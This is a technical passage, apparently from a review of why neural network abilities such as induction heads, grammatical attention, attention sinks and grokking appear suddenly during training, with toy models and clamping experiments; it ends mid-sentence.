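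$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

If every quantum improves the predictions that use it by the same amount, the loss still to be removed after $n$ quanta is the sum of the remaining frequencies, which is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. To get a curve over training, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. After $S$ steps the model then has about $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, up to a constant, and

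$$L(S) - L_\infty \propto S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

This is a smooth power law like those researchers often see in practice, even though the network learns each quantum suddenly. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth quantum takes 25 times as long to learn as the first and reduces the average loss by one twenty-fifth as much. Later jumps are therefore rarer and much harder to see.

To check that sudden drops in loss can average out to a smooth curve in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contain an odd or even number of ones (their parity). Extra bits in the input identify the puzzle, and some puzzles occur far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, and the average loss fell smoothly.

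That experiment shows that sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve, but its task was designed to consist of separate skills, and natural text may not be divided that way. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of language models of increasing size. Some tokens improved at one particular size, but most improved at several, which they take to mean that most predictions depend on several quanta. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a sharp curve counts as one quantum and a gradual curve as many. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation and that, with only one seed per model size, some of the sharp curves might be noise.

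They also tried to find quanta directly, by grouping tokens for which the gradient of the loss points in a similar direction. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Discrete skills could still be real, since the error may come from the assumption that the time needed to learn each skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

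### A search for hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps that the loss curve conceals. Separating the loss by example isn't always enough, because one prediction may draw on several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore also separate it by direction in the space of weights. For an example $x$ and a set of perpendicular directions $b$,

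$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

Each term multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to movement along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along it. The full method, POLCA, also corrects for the curvature of the loss surface and uses the directions in which that surface curves most. Adding up the terms for each example and direction over training gives each pair its own loss curve. The researchers then group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

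The first test of POLCA used a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by the digit's position in the answer, but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a one. At most 51% of the examples in any of these groups involved carrying, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had a breakthrough that late. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of examples with a common grammatical role, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The POLCA curves for these groups changed suddenly while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

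The recovery of carrying is good evidence that the method finds real skills, because the researchers knew in advance which examples required it. The 35.5% figure is less informative about suddenness. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most, and every curve has such a moment, so the figure includes late changes even if they are gradual. They also discard directions along which the average loss rises. Within each remaining direction, they discard examples whose loss rises, which removed almost half of the tokens on average in the addition task. A fall in loss along one direction may partly cancel a rise along another, so a jump in a separated curve does not necessarily mean that the model's abilities jumped.

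The experiments used small models with very frequent checkpoints, and the method takes a lot of compute to apply to large ones. This work gives some support to Nanda and colleagues' conjecture, but nobody has yet shown that large language models do most of their learning in sudden jumps.

### Progress during a plateau

A drop in the loss can be real and sudden even when the weights have been moving towards the solution for a long time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a single parity puzzle. In one version, the input has 50 bits and the answer depends on three of them. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits, and a rule that uses two correct bits and one wrong one does no better than chance. Many kinds of network still solved the puzzle. Their loss and accuracy usually stayed at chance level for a long time, then improved rapidly.

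Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that sudden improvement does not come from training searching at random until it happens upon the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should succeed early, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples the network saw. Making the network wider eventually stopped helping, although more neurons should speed up a random search.

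Their analysis points instead to a weak but consistent signal. In a simple starting network, the average gradient on the weights for relevant bits differs from the gradient on the others. With $n$ bits, of which $k$ are relevant, the difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or about one fiftieth in this example. Small batches of data are too noisy to reveal it in one step, but its effect accumulates over many. They prove that an idealised network, which learns in continuous time without noise, spends almost all the time before success with an error rate above 49% when $k$ is at least three and $n$ is large. A plateau and a sudden drop can therefore occur without a chance event to start the drop.

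Barak and colleagues detected this hidden progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while the loss was flat, and it distinguished these runs from networks trained on noise. Computing it doesn't require knowing which three bits matter, but it would be much less useful in a language model, where thousands of skills change the weights at once and a large change could come from any of them.

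More specific progress measures usually require researchers to know the answer, such as the correct positions for Gopalani and Hu's attention measure, or a description of the finished circuit for the restricted and excluded losses of Nanda and colleagues. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that such measures may not work on other tasks. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tests whether two types of existing measure give early warning of a sudden improvement on unseen data. All four runs it uses had clearly shown such an improvement, so the test can show that a measure moves early but not how often it would raise a false alarm. Researchers would need to test a warning system on runs whose outcomes they didn't know, including some with no sudden improvement.

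### A test for calling a change sudden

A claim that a change is sudden should meet four conditions:

- The measure is continuous, and preferably the loss on the predictions that the new ability should affect.
- The time axis is linear and starts at the beginning of training.
- Several checkpoints fall within the change itself.
- The curves come from single runs, with several seeds shown separately.

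It also helps to report how long the change took relative to the training time before it. The change's share of the whole run is a poor substitute because it shrinks if training continues for longer.

The induction bump in Olsson and colleagues' small models meets most of these conditions. It appears in the loss of single runs, and roughly 50 checkpoints fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. However, each model was trained with only one seed, and the full-scale models also have too few checkpoints.

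The change is less abrupt than its reputation suggests, because the window in which it happens is as long as the training before it. Olsson and colleagues also give a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens for small models, which is twice as long as the training before it. Both windows probably include some time on either side of the steepest part, so the change itself may be quicker. An explanation of the bump has to account for learning that speeds up after a wait, but not for a jump within a few steps.

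## Other abrupt changes: grammar, attention sinks and delayed generalisation

Several other structures appear suddenly during training, but some attention heads develop slowly. An explanation of why the induction head forms suddenly has to fit both facts, so the slow heads would count against any explanation that implied every head must form suddenly.

### Heads that follow grammar

BERT is a masked language model, so it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. After training, some of its heads attend mostly to words with a particular grammatical relation to the current word. If the hidden word is "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head might attend to the verb and another to the adjective. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this syntactic attention structure. They trained BERT with three seeds to find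 out when the structure forms and whether the model needs it.

They measure the structure by picking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often it links a word to the correct partner. They measure grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

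In every run, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The accuracy of the grammatical links rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise steeply only after that, while the loss was still falling. The drop in the loss therefore contains two changes, with the internal structure forming before the grammatical ability.

Chen and colleagues date each change to the point where its curve accelerates most, which doesn't by itself show suddenness. Their other checks are more convincing. Both changes stayed sharp under continuous measures (the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence). They also stayed sharp when plotted against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so a temporary increase in step size doesn't explain them. The whole drop took about half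 as long as the training before it.

### Training without the grammatical structure

The order of events doesn't prove that the structure produces the ability. In fact, across 25 finished BERT models that differ only in their seed, the accuracy of the grammatical links doesn't correlate with the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the structure during training, by adding a term to the loss:

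$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss and $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$. The score $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from one word to the other, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

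| Treatment of the structure | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, neither of the two changes clearly appeared, and the model ended with a higher loss and a lower BLiMP score of 0.67. That score is still well above chance, so the model's grammatical ability depends only partly on the structure. Encouraging the structure didn't improve grammar either, and it made the loss much worse.

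Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty probably also discouraged attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

The suppressed model's loss also dropped abruptly, at around step 6,000. It seems to have learned to use more distant context instead. Its predictions from short passages then improved in separate jumps, starting with the longest of these passages, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

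The two ways of using context appear to compete. Suppressing the grammatical structure for only 3,000 steps made it form earlier and more strongly once the penalty ended, although the improvement in loss faded with longer training. As the suppression was lengthened, the jump came later and became weaker, and eventually it disappeared. Models did worst when the suppression ended at around step 6,000, in the middle of the other change. Whether a structure forms suddenly can therefore depend on what the rest of the network has already learned, so an explanation based on a single isolated head would be incomplete.

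### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still attend to something. In most language models, many heads then put their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vector is unusually short in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. When they replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token independently, sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that first-token attention rose sharply during the training of an ordinary model, but much less in a model with a gate that can turn down a head's output. Both papers' results support the view that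 sinks give a head a way to leave the residual stream nearly unchanged.

Induction heads also use attention sinks. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, observed that these heads mostly attend to the first token on ordinary text and switch to matching when a sequence repeats.

Gu and colleagues saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run in a model with 60 million parameters. A lower learning rate delayed them. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares the timing of sinks and induction heads in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only 1 billion of the model's 7 billion weights. Xu counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times a baseline level and no other pattern Xu tested for is stronger. The table gives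 the first checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model passed a given mark.

| Model | Length of training | At least 3 induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | Half of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 | 23 | 264 | 264 |
| OLMoE | 5,117 | 20 | 41 | 419 |

According to Xu, OLMo and OLMoE were both trained on the DCLM dataset. In both models, the induction circuit had reached its final size by 20 to 23 billion tokens, though not its final set of heads. Attention sinks made up half of all heads only after 10 to 20 times as much training. Xu concludes that the two structures form in separate events. The order is clear in OLMo, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold for sinks. In OLMoE, the ratio shrinks from 21 to 2 if the threshold is 10% of heads instead of half. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20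 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed much earlier.

Sinks grew no faster on average in OLMo than in OLMoE or Pythia, although Xu describes the growth as sharp in OLMo and gradual in the other two. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. OLMoE gained 0.46 points per billion between 20 and 104 billion tokens, and Pythia gained 0.48 between 6 and 80 billion. OLMo's sinks may still have formed in a quick burst, but there are no checkpoints between 117 and 264 billion tokens, a gap longer than all the training before it, so we can tell only that they formed late. Each model also had only one training run.

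Li used 13 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to measure how strongly attention sinks damp the differences between positions that repeated attention could otherwise amplify. The damping was absent up to 1.1 billion training tokens, reached 14% of its final strength at 2.1 billion and half at 8.4 billion, and kept growing until training ended at 300 billion. Even if sinks first appear abruptly, this effect builds up over much of training.

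### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, give a clearer contrast with induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt identify them by patching, which means replacing a component's output with one from another run. They first average a head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task, such as translating single words. Then they shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the saved average. The head's score is

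$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the final question. A high score means that this one head can restore much of the missing information about the task.

In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and were still increasing slowly when training ended. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve around when induction heads appeared, then improved gradually for the rest of training.

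This evidence is limited because Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints per model, and because they averaged each head's score over many tasks, which could hide sudden gains on individual ones.

A head's function-vector score also depends on what the head contributes to the output, not on how sharp its attention is, and the two can develop at different speeds. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a head that, in the finished model, attends to the second mention of an item and suppresses it. In a model with 160 million parameters, the head's attention to that mention rose from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.849 at step 3,000, about 91% of its final value. At step 3,000, its suppressing effect was only about 22% of its final strength. This is only one head, chosen because of what it does in the finished model, but it shows that attention can sharpen quickly while the head's effect on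 predictions is still growing. A slow rise in function-vector scores is therefore compatible with theories in which attention patterns sharpen abruptly.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. This step is probably not necessary, because Şahin and colleagues' model learned such tasks at the usual time despite much weaker induction.

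Xu found similar role changes among induction heads. Of all the heads that were in the circuit when it first formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. Some early induction heads in Pythia and OLMoE became attention sinks, and removing them no longer harmed induction. Others in OLMoE switched to finding earlier copies of the current token and still contributed to induction. The ability appears early and lasts, but the heads behind it can change long afterwards. A theory of sudden formation therefore has to explain why the first working circuit appears, but not why the finished model uses the heads it does.

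### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has learned its training examples. Nanda and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and used all of these training pairs at every step, so each epoch (a full pass through the training data) was one step. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others until roughly epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

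The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. One frequency would not be enough, because with $k=14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With all five frequencies and coefficients of 1, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

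Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could use two measures to track its formation. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the network's output, so it falls as the general solution improves. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the error of the remaining output on the training pairs. It is low if the network can still answer from memory, and rises as the network comes to rely on the general solution. The measures show three phases.

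| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

*A Toy Model of Universality* found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks trained on other operations of the same mathematical type.

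### Why a gradually built circuit can give a late jump

During circuit formation, the network contains both a general solution and a memorised one. Their outputs agree on the training pairs, so the training loss stays low. On an unseen pair, the memorised solution doesn't produce the correct answer, and its output can outweigh that of the general solution.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually shifts the network from the memorised solution to the general one. The general solution fits the training pairs with smaller weights, so moving towards it reduces the effect of the decay without raising the loss. Once the general solution fits those pairs well by itself, the gradient no longer maintains the weights behind the memorised solution. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay alone removes 0.1% of a weight per step. A weight that the gradient doesn't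 maintain would halve in about 700 steps and shrink to 1% of its original size over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup.

This can produce a jump, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on an unseen pair the general circuit gives the correct answer a score of 8, the memorised part gives one wrong answer a score of 12, and the other 111 answers score 0. The softmax then gives the correct answer a probability of 1.8%. If the memorised part's score halves to 6 while the general circuit's stays at 8, that probability rises to 85%. All unseen pairs depend on the same general circuit, so many of them can improve at about the same time.

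The experiments suggest that weight decay is important for grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that reducing it delayed grokking, and that their networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Barez and colleagues add that the theory of competing circuits successfully predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution loses it after further training on too little data.

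### How this differs from an induction head

In grokking, a model performs well on its training examples long before it performs well on new ones. Language models mostly see fresh text at each step, so their training loss already reflects performance on new text. The induction bump appears in that loss, so the removal of memorised answers to repeated examples can't explain it.

Grokking and induction head formation also differ in their hidden progress. In grokking, most of the general circuit exists before the network's performance on unseen pairs improves. Nobody has found an equally complete but masked induction circuit before the bump. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, Xu measured attention to the correct token at less than 4 times the baseline at 1.1 billion training tokens, and 172 times at 6.3 billion. The head had started to change earlier, as the effective number of directions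 in its output rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. But this number rises in many kinds of specialized head, so the increase doesn't show that the head was already learning to match tokens.

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on enough data to close the gap between the loss on training pairs and the loss on unseen pairs. Both losses still stayed high for a number of epochs and then fell sharply together. Competition between circuits explains why performance on unseen pairs lags behind in grokking, but it doesn't explain why the loss falls suddenly even without a lag. This sudden fall is the part of grokking most relevant to induction heads.

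## Components that are useful only together

An induction circuit has to find the previous token, match it against the current one and copy the token that came next. A model gains little from doing only one of these, and a common explanation for why the circuit forms suddenly builds on this. When a model's output depends on a product of several parts, the gradient on each part scales with the size of the others. All the parts therefore learn slowly while they are small, and each learns faster as the others grow.

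Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the mathematics for networks made only of matrix multiplications. Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) used the same idea to explain S-shaped loss curves, which stay flat, drop and flatten again. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea on induction heads.

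### One, two and three factors

Suppose a model consists of $N$ adjustable numbers $x_1,\dots,x_N$, its output is their product $P$, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-P)^2 .$$

Gradient descent with very small steps then changes each factor at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (1-P)\prod_{j\ne i} x_j .$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The term $1-P$ is the remaining error, and the product that follows it contains every factor except $x_i$. If all the factors start at 0.01, they have identical gradients, so they stay equal and a single number $x$ describes them all.

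With one factor, the rate is $1-x$. Learning is fastest at the start and slows as the error shrinks, so there is no plateau.

With two factors, $dx/dt = x(1-x^2)$, and the product $P=x^2$ follows

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = 2P(1-P), \qquad t = \frac12 \ln\frac{P\,(1-P_0)}{P_0\,(1-P)} .$$

The starting value $P_0$ is 0.0001, so the product reaches one half at $t = \frac12\ln 9999 \approx 4.6$. Going from 10% to 90% takes $\frac12\ln 81 \approx 2.2$.

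With three factors, $dx/dt = x^2(1-x^3)$. While $x$ is small this is close to $x^2$, which means that $1/x$ falls by about one per unit of time. It starts at 100 and has to come down to about 1, so the wait is about 100. The exact time is

$$t = \frac{1}{x_0}-\frac1x+\int_{x_0}^{x}\frac{y}{1-y^3}\,dy .$$

| Number of factors | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
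| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 2.0 |

The last column hardly changes. Three factors that depend on one another finish their rise about as quickly as one factor learning alone. The extra factors add a wait before the rise, and the rise looks sudden because it takes only about 2% as long as the wait.

During the wait, the three factors grow tenfold, from 0.01 to about 0.1 at $t=90$. Their product is still only 0.001, so the loss has barely fallen, from 0.500 to 0.499.

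### Leaving the saddle point

When all the factors are zero, the gradient is also zero, even though increasing them together would lower the loss. This is a saddle point, and training that starts near one moves away slowly at first.

How slowly the factors grow at first depends on how many there are. Near zero, the two-factor loss is roughly $\frac12 - x_1x_2$. This surface curves downwards in the useful direction, so the factors grow exponentially, doubling every 0.7 units of time. The three-factor loss is roughly $\frac12 - x_1x_2x_3$, and at the saddle even its curvature is zero. The first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes 50 units of time, the next takes 25, and the one after that takes 12.5.

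The wait is about $\ln(1/x_0)$ with two factors and about $1/x_0$ with three, so the starting size $x_0$ matters much more with three.

| Starting value of each factor | Time to 50%, two factors | Time to 50%, three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99.1 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999.1 |

A fourth factor would lengthen the wait to about $1/(2x_0^2)$, which is 5,000 for a starting value of 0.01.

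If one of three factors is fixed at its final value of 1, the other two behave exactly like the two-factor model, and the wait drops from 99 to 4.6. If two factors are fixed at 1, the third learns without a plateau. An experimenter who could supply finished parts to a real network might use this to count how many parts depend on one another.

### From single numbers to networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with nothing nonlinear in between. One matrix could compute the same output, but the stack learns differently. Saxe and colleagues showed that, for suitable inputs and initial weights, learning splits into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. With a single hidden layer, a mode follows

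$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the mode in the two layers, $s$ is the strength of the relationship in the data, and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. With $s=\tau=1$, this is the two-factor model.

The wait and the rise are both roughly proportional to $1/s$, so a network with several modes of different strengths learns the strongest first and can show a series of plateaus and drops.

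The formula for a single mode assumes initial weights that already line up with the patterns in the data. Saxe and colleagues therefore also trained linear networks from small random weights, on a task whose categories form a tree, and the formula still described the learning curves well. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on the same task, although the researchers expect this to depend on the problem. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) builds a related product model with many skills and compares it with a two-layer network that learns many parity puzzles at once.

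Jermyn and Shlegeris replaced the single numbers with vectors. In their simplest case, the model has to reproduce a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Randomly chosen vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the correct ones. The loss first falls a little as the useless components shrink, then stays flat until the small correct components have grown.

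In the same model, trained with plain gradient descent, the plateau disappeared when the target had full rank. With many vectors to learn, some of the initial ones already overlap with those that make up the target, and the separate rises merge. An attention head is closer to the low-rank case. Its query and key vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, which limits the rank of the matrix that produces its attention scores.

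### A task that needs an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Every training example has five tokens: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a query image. The query matches one of the first two images, and the model has to give the matching image's label.

The images are handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. A separate, fixed image network turns them into vectors. The standard setup uses 50 classes of character and 5 labels. Each character's label changes at random from one example to the next, so the model can't learn which label belongs to which character and has to look in the context. The loss counts only the final prediction.

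Random guessing among the five labels would give 20% accuracy. The model soon reached about 50% and stayed there, with a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It had learned to give equal probability to the two labels in the context, but not to choose between them. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The model also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had not memorised the examples.

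Second-layer heads became induction heads at the same time. The researchers measured this by subtracting a head's attention to the wrong label from its attention to the correct one. Cutting the direct route from first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because first-layer heads contribute through the second layer.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

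Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out which parts of the model delay one another's learning. They retrained the model with some of its computations fixed at their ideal values from the first step. Unlike in ablation, the rest of the network learns with the finished part already present.

They kept only the strongest second-layer head, which goes through a phase change even by itself, and clamped different parts around it. The table gives the length of the drop where they report it.

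| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same curve |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, about 75,000 |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | A small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 |
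| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to an exponential fall |

The paper calls the units iterations, but they are probably training examples. A standard run trains the model on a million examples in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 steps.

The curves follow the pattern of the toy model. With two parts left to learn, a phase change remains. With one, the plateau disappears or nearly does. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact:

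- The previous-token subcircuit attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The match subcircuit compares the query with those copied tokens.
- The copy subcircuit carries the chosen label to the output.

Earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

Clamping the previous-token head's attention pattern had little effect. This is consistent with the account, because even with a perfect pattern, the head must still learn to write information about the previous token into the residual stream, and the second layer must learn to read it there. The smeared-key experiment gave a similar result in a different model, where supplying the preceding token made the phase change happen earlier but did not remove it.

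### How they made the clamps

Singh and colleagues supplied a finished first layer by copying its weights from a trained model. The second layer learned much faster when the copied weights came from a run with the same initial weights than when they came from a run with a different seed. Trained models can store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a first layer from a different seed may put information in directions that the new second layer can't yet use.

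They therefore clamped activations instead. They supplied matching by forcing the second-layer head to put all its attention on the correct label, and copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's scores for those labels. Supplying the previous-token step took two passes through the model. It also made the remaining task slightly easier, because the copied tokens and the original ones no longer had to share the residual stream.

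In another experiment, they clamped one second-layer head to an imperfect match and left the others free. At full strength, the loss fell exponentially. As they weakened the match, the loss fell more slowly, and at zero strength the usual phase change returned. This is better evidence than a single comparison with and without the match, because the shape of the loss curve changed step by step with the match's strength.

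The loss still fell exponentially even when the head attended only to the wrong label. The network copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. So the rest of the network needs only a signal that reliably separates the two labels, which doesn't have to be the match in its usual form.

Clamping also gave a clearer result than progress measures did. For the progress measures, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, perfected one part in each and measured the loss. The loss still dropped suddenly, even when copying was the only part left imperfect. In an ordinary run, the network learns copying slowly while matching is poor and quickly once matching improves. A curve of copying quality across checkpoints therefore shows the phase change of the whole circuit.

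### More classes and more labels

If three subcircuits have to grow together, making any one of them harder to learn should delay the phase change. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the data, and found that the phase change came later when they increased either the number of character classes or the number of labels.

Clamping the other subcircuits revealed the source of each delay. Extra classes slowed matching but not copying, probably because the model had to tell more characters apart. Extra labels slowed copying a great deal but did not slow matching. When only the previous-token step was clamped, matching and copying still had to form together, so both changes to the data caused a delay and the two causes were hard to separate.

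This is one of the more convincing results in the paper, because the decomposition explains an effect that the researchers did not use to find it. The main clamping results held for five sets of initial weights. The effect of the data held for most of them, but in some runs the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

The same reasoning suggests that a language model with a larger vocabulary might form induction heads later, since it has more tokens to copy. The experiment tested only small sets of labels, so this is still a hypothesis about language models.

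### Spare heads

All eight second-layer heads in the full model showed some induction behaviour, but most were unnecessary. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy to about 98%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Keeping only the strongest head also gave about 98%, so the weaker heads together could replace it.

Such redundancy can hide a head's importance in studies that remove heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did. Turning off all but one of the second-layer heads showed each head's importance much more clearly, and the heads that performed best alone were generally those with the most accurate attention.

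The first layer also has redundant heads. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads, with no fixed pairing between them. The other five first-layer heads help with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed those five but kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34%, whereas removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85%. The copy subcircuit therefore also runs through both layers, and the three subcircuits are less cleanly divided than their names suggest.

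One test of whether the extra heads help during training was to retrain the model with only one second-layer head. The model could still learn the task whichever head was kept, but the phase change came later than with all eight, and at a different time for each head. The strongest head in the full model was also the quickest to learn alone. The rest of the order did not match, since the second head to emerge in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone.

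The product account could explain the head start. Eight heads begin with different random weights, and the one whose parts happen to fit together best can leave the plateau first. The model also adds the heads' outputs, so weak contributions from several heads could strengthen the gradient on whatever they share.

### When the other weights grow first

Singh and colleagues prove that their vector version of the toy model has a saddle point where everything is zero. Their transformer's plateau can't be at that point, because a model with no output would spread its probability evenly over five labels and have a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61, while the plateau is at 0.69. The network has therefore already learned something by the time it gets stuck again at the plateau.

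Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, show how a second saddle point of this kind can arise. They analyse a transformer with one single-head attention layer that learns to predict the next token in an artificial sequence. The next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability, and otherwise is drawn from a fixed distribution in which one token is much more common than the rest.

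The model has an embedding matrix $W_0$, query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and an output matrix $W_1$. At first, all their entries are small random numbers of size $\varepsilon$. The embedding and output matrices form a product of two factors, so each has a gradient of order $\varepsilon$. Attention has to pass through many more factors. From the equations in *Focus and Dilution*, the gradient on the query matrix scales roughly as

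$$\|W_0\|^3\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_K\| .$$

If every matrix has size 0.01, this is about $10^{-10}$, compared with 0.01 for the embedding and output matrices. Those two therefore grow while the query and key matrices barely change.

This continues until the model predicts each token's overall frequency, whatever the input. That is the best it can do without attention, and the gradient vanishes again. But $W_0$ and $W_1$ are no longer small, so only the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ remains to be built. Near this second saddle point,

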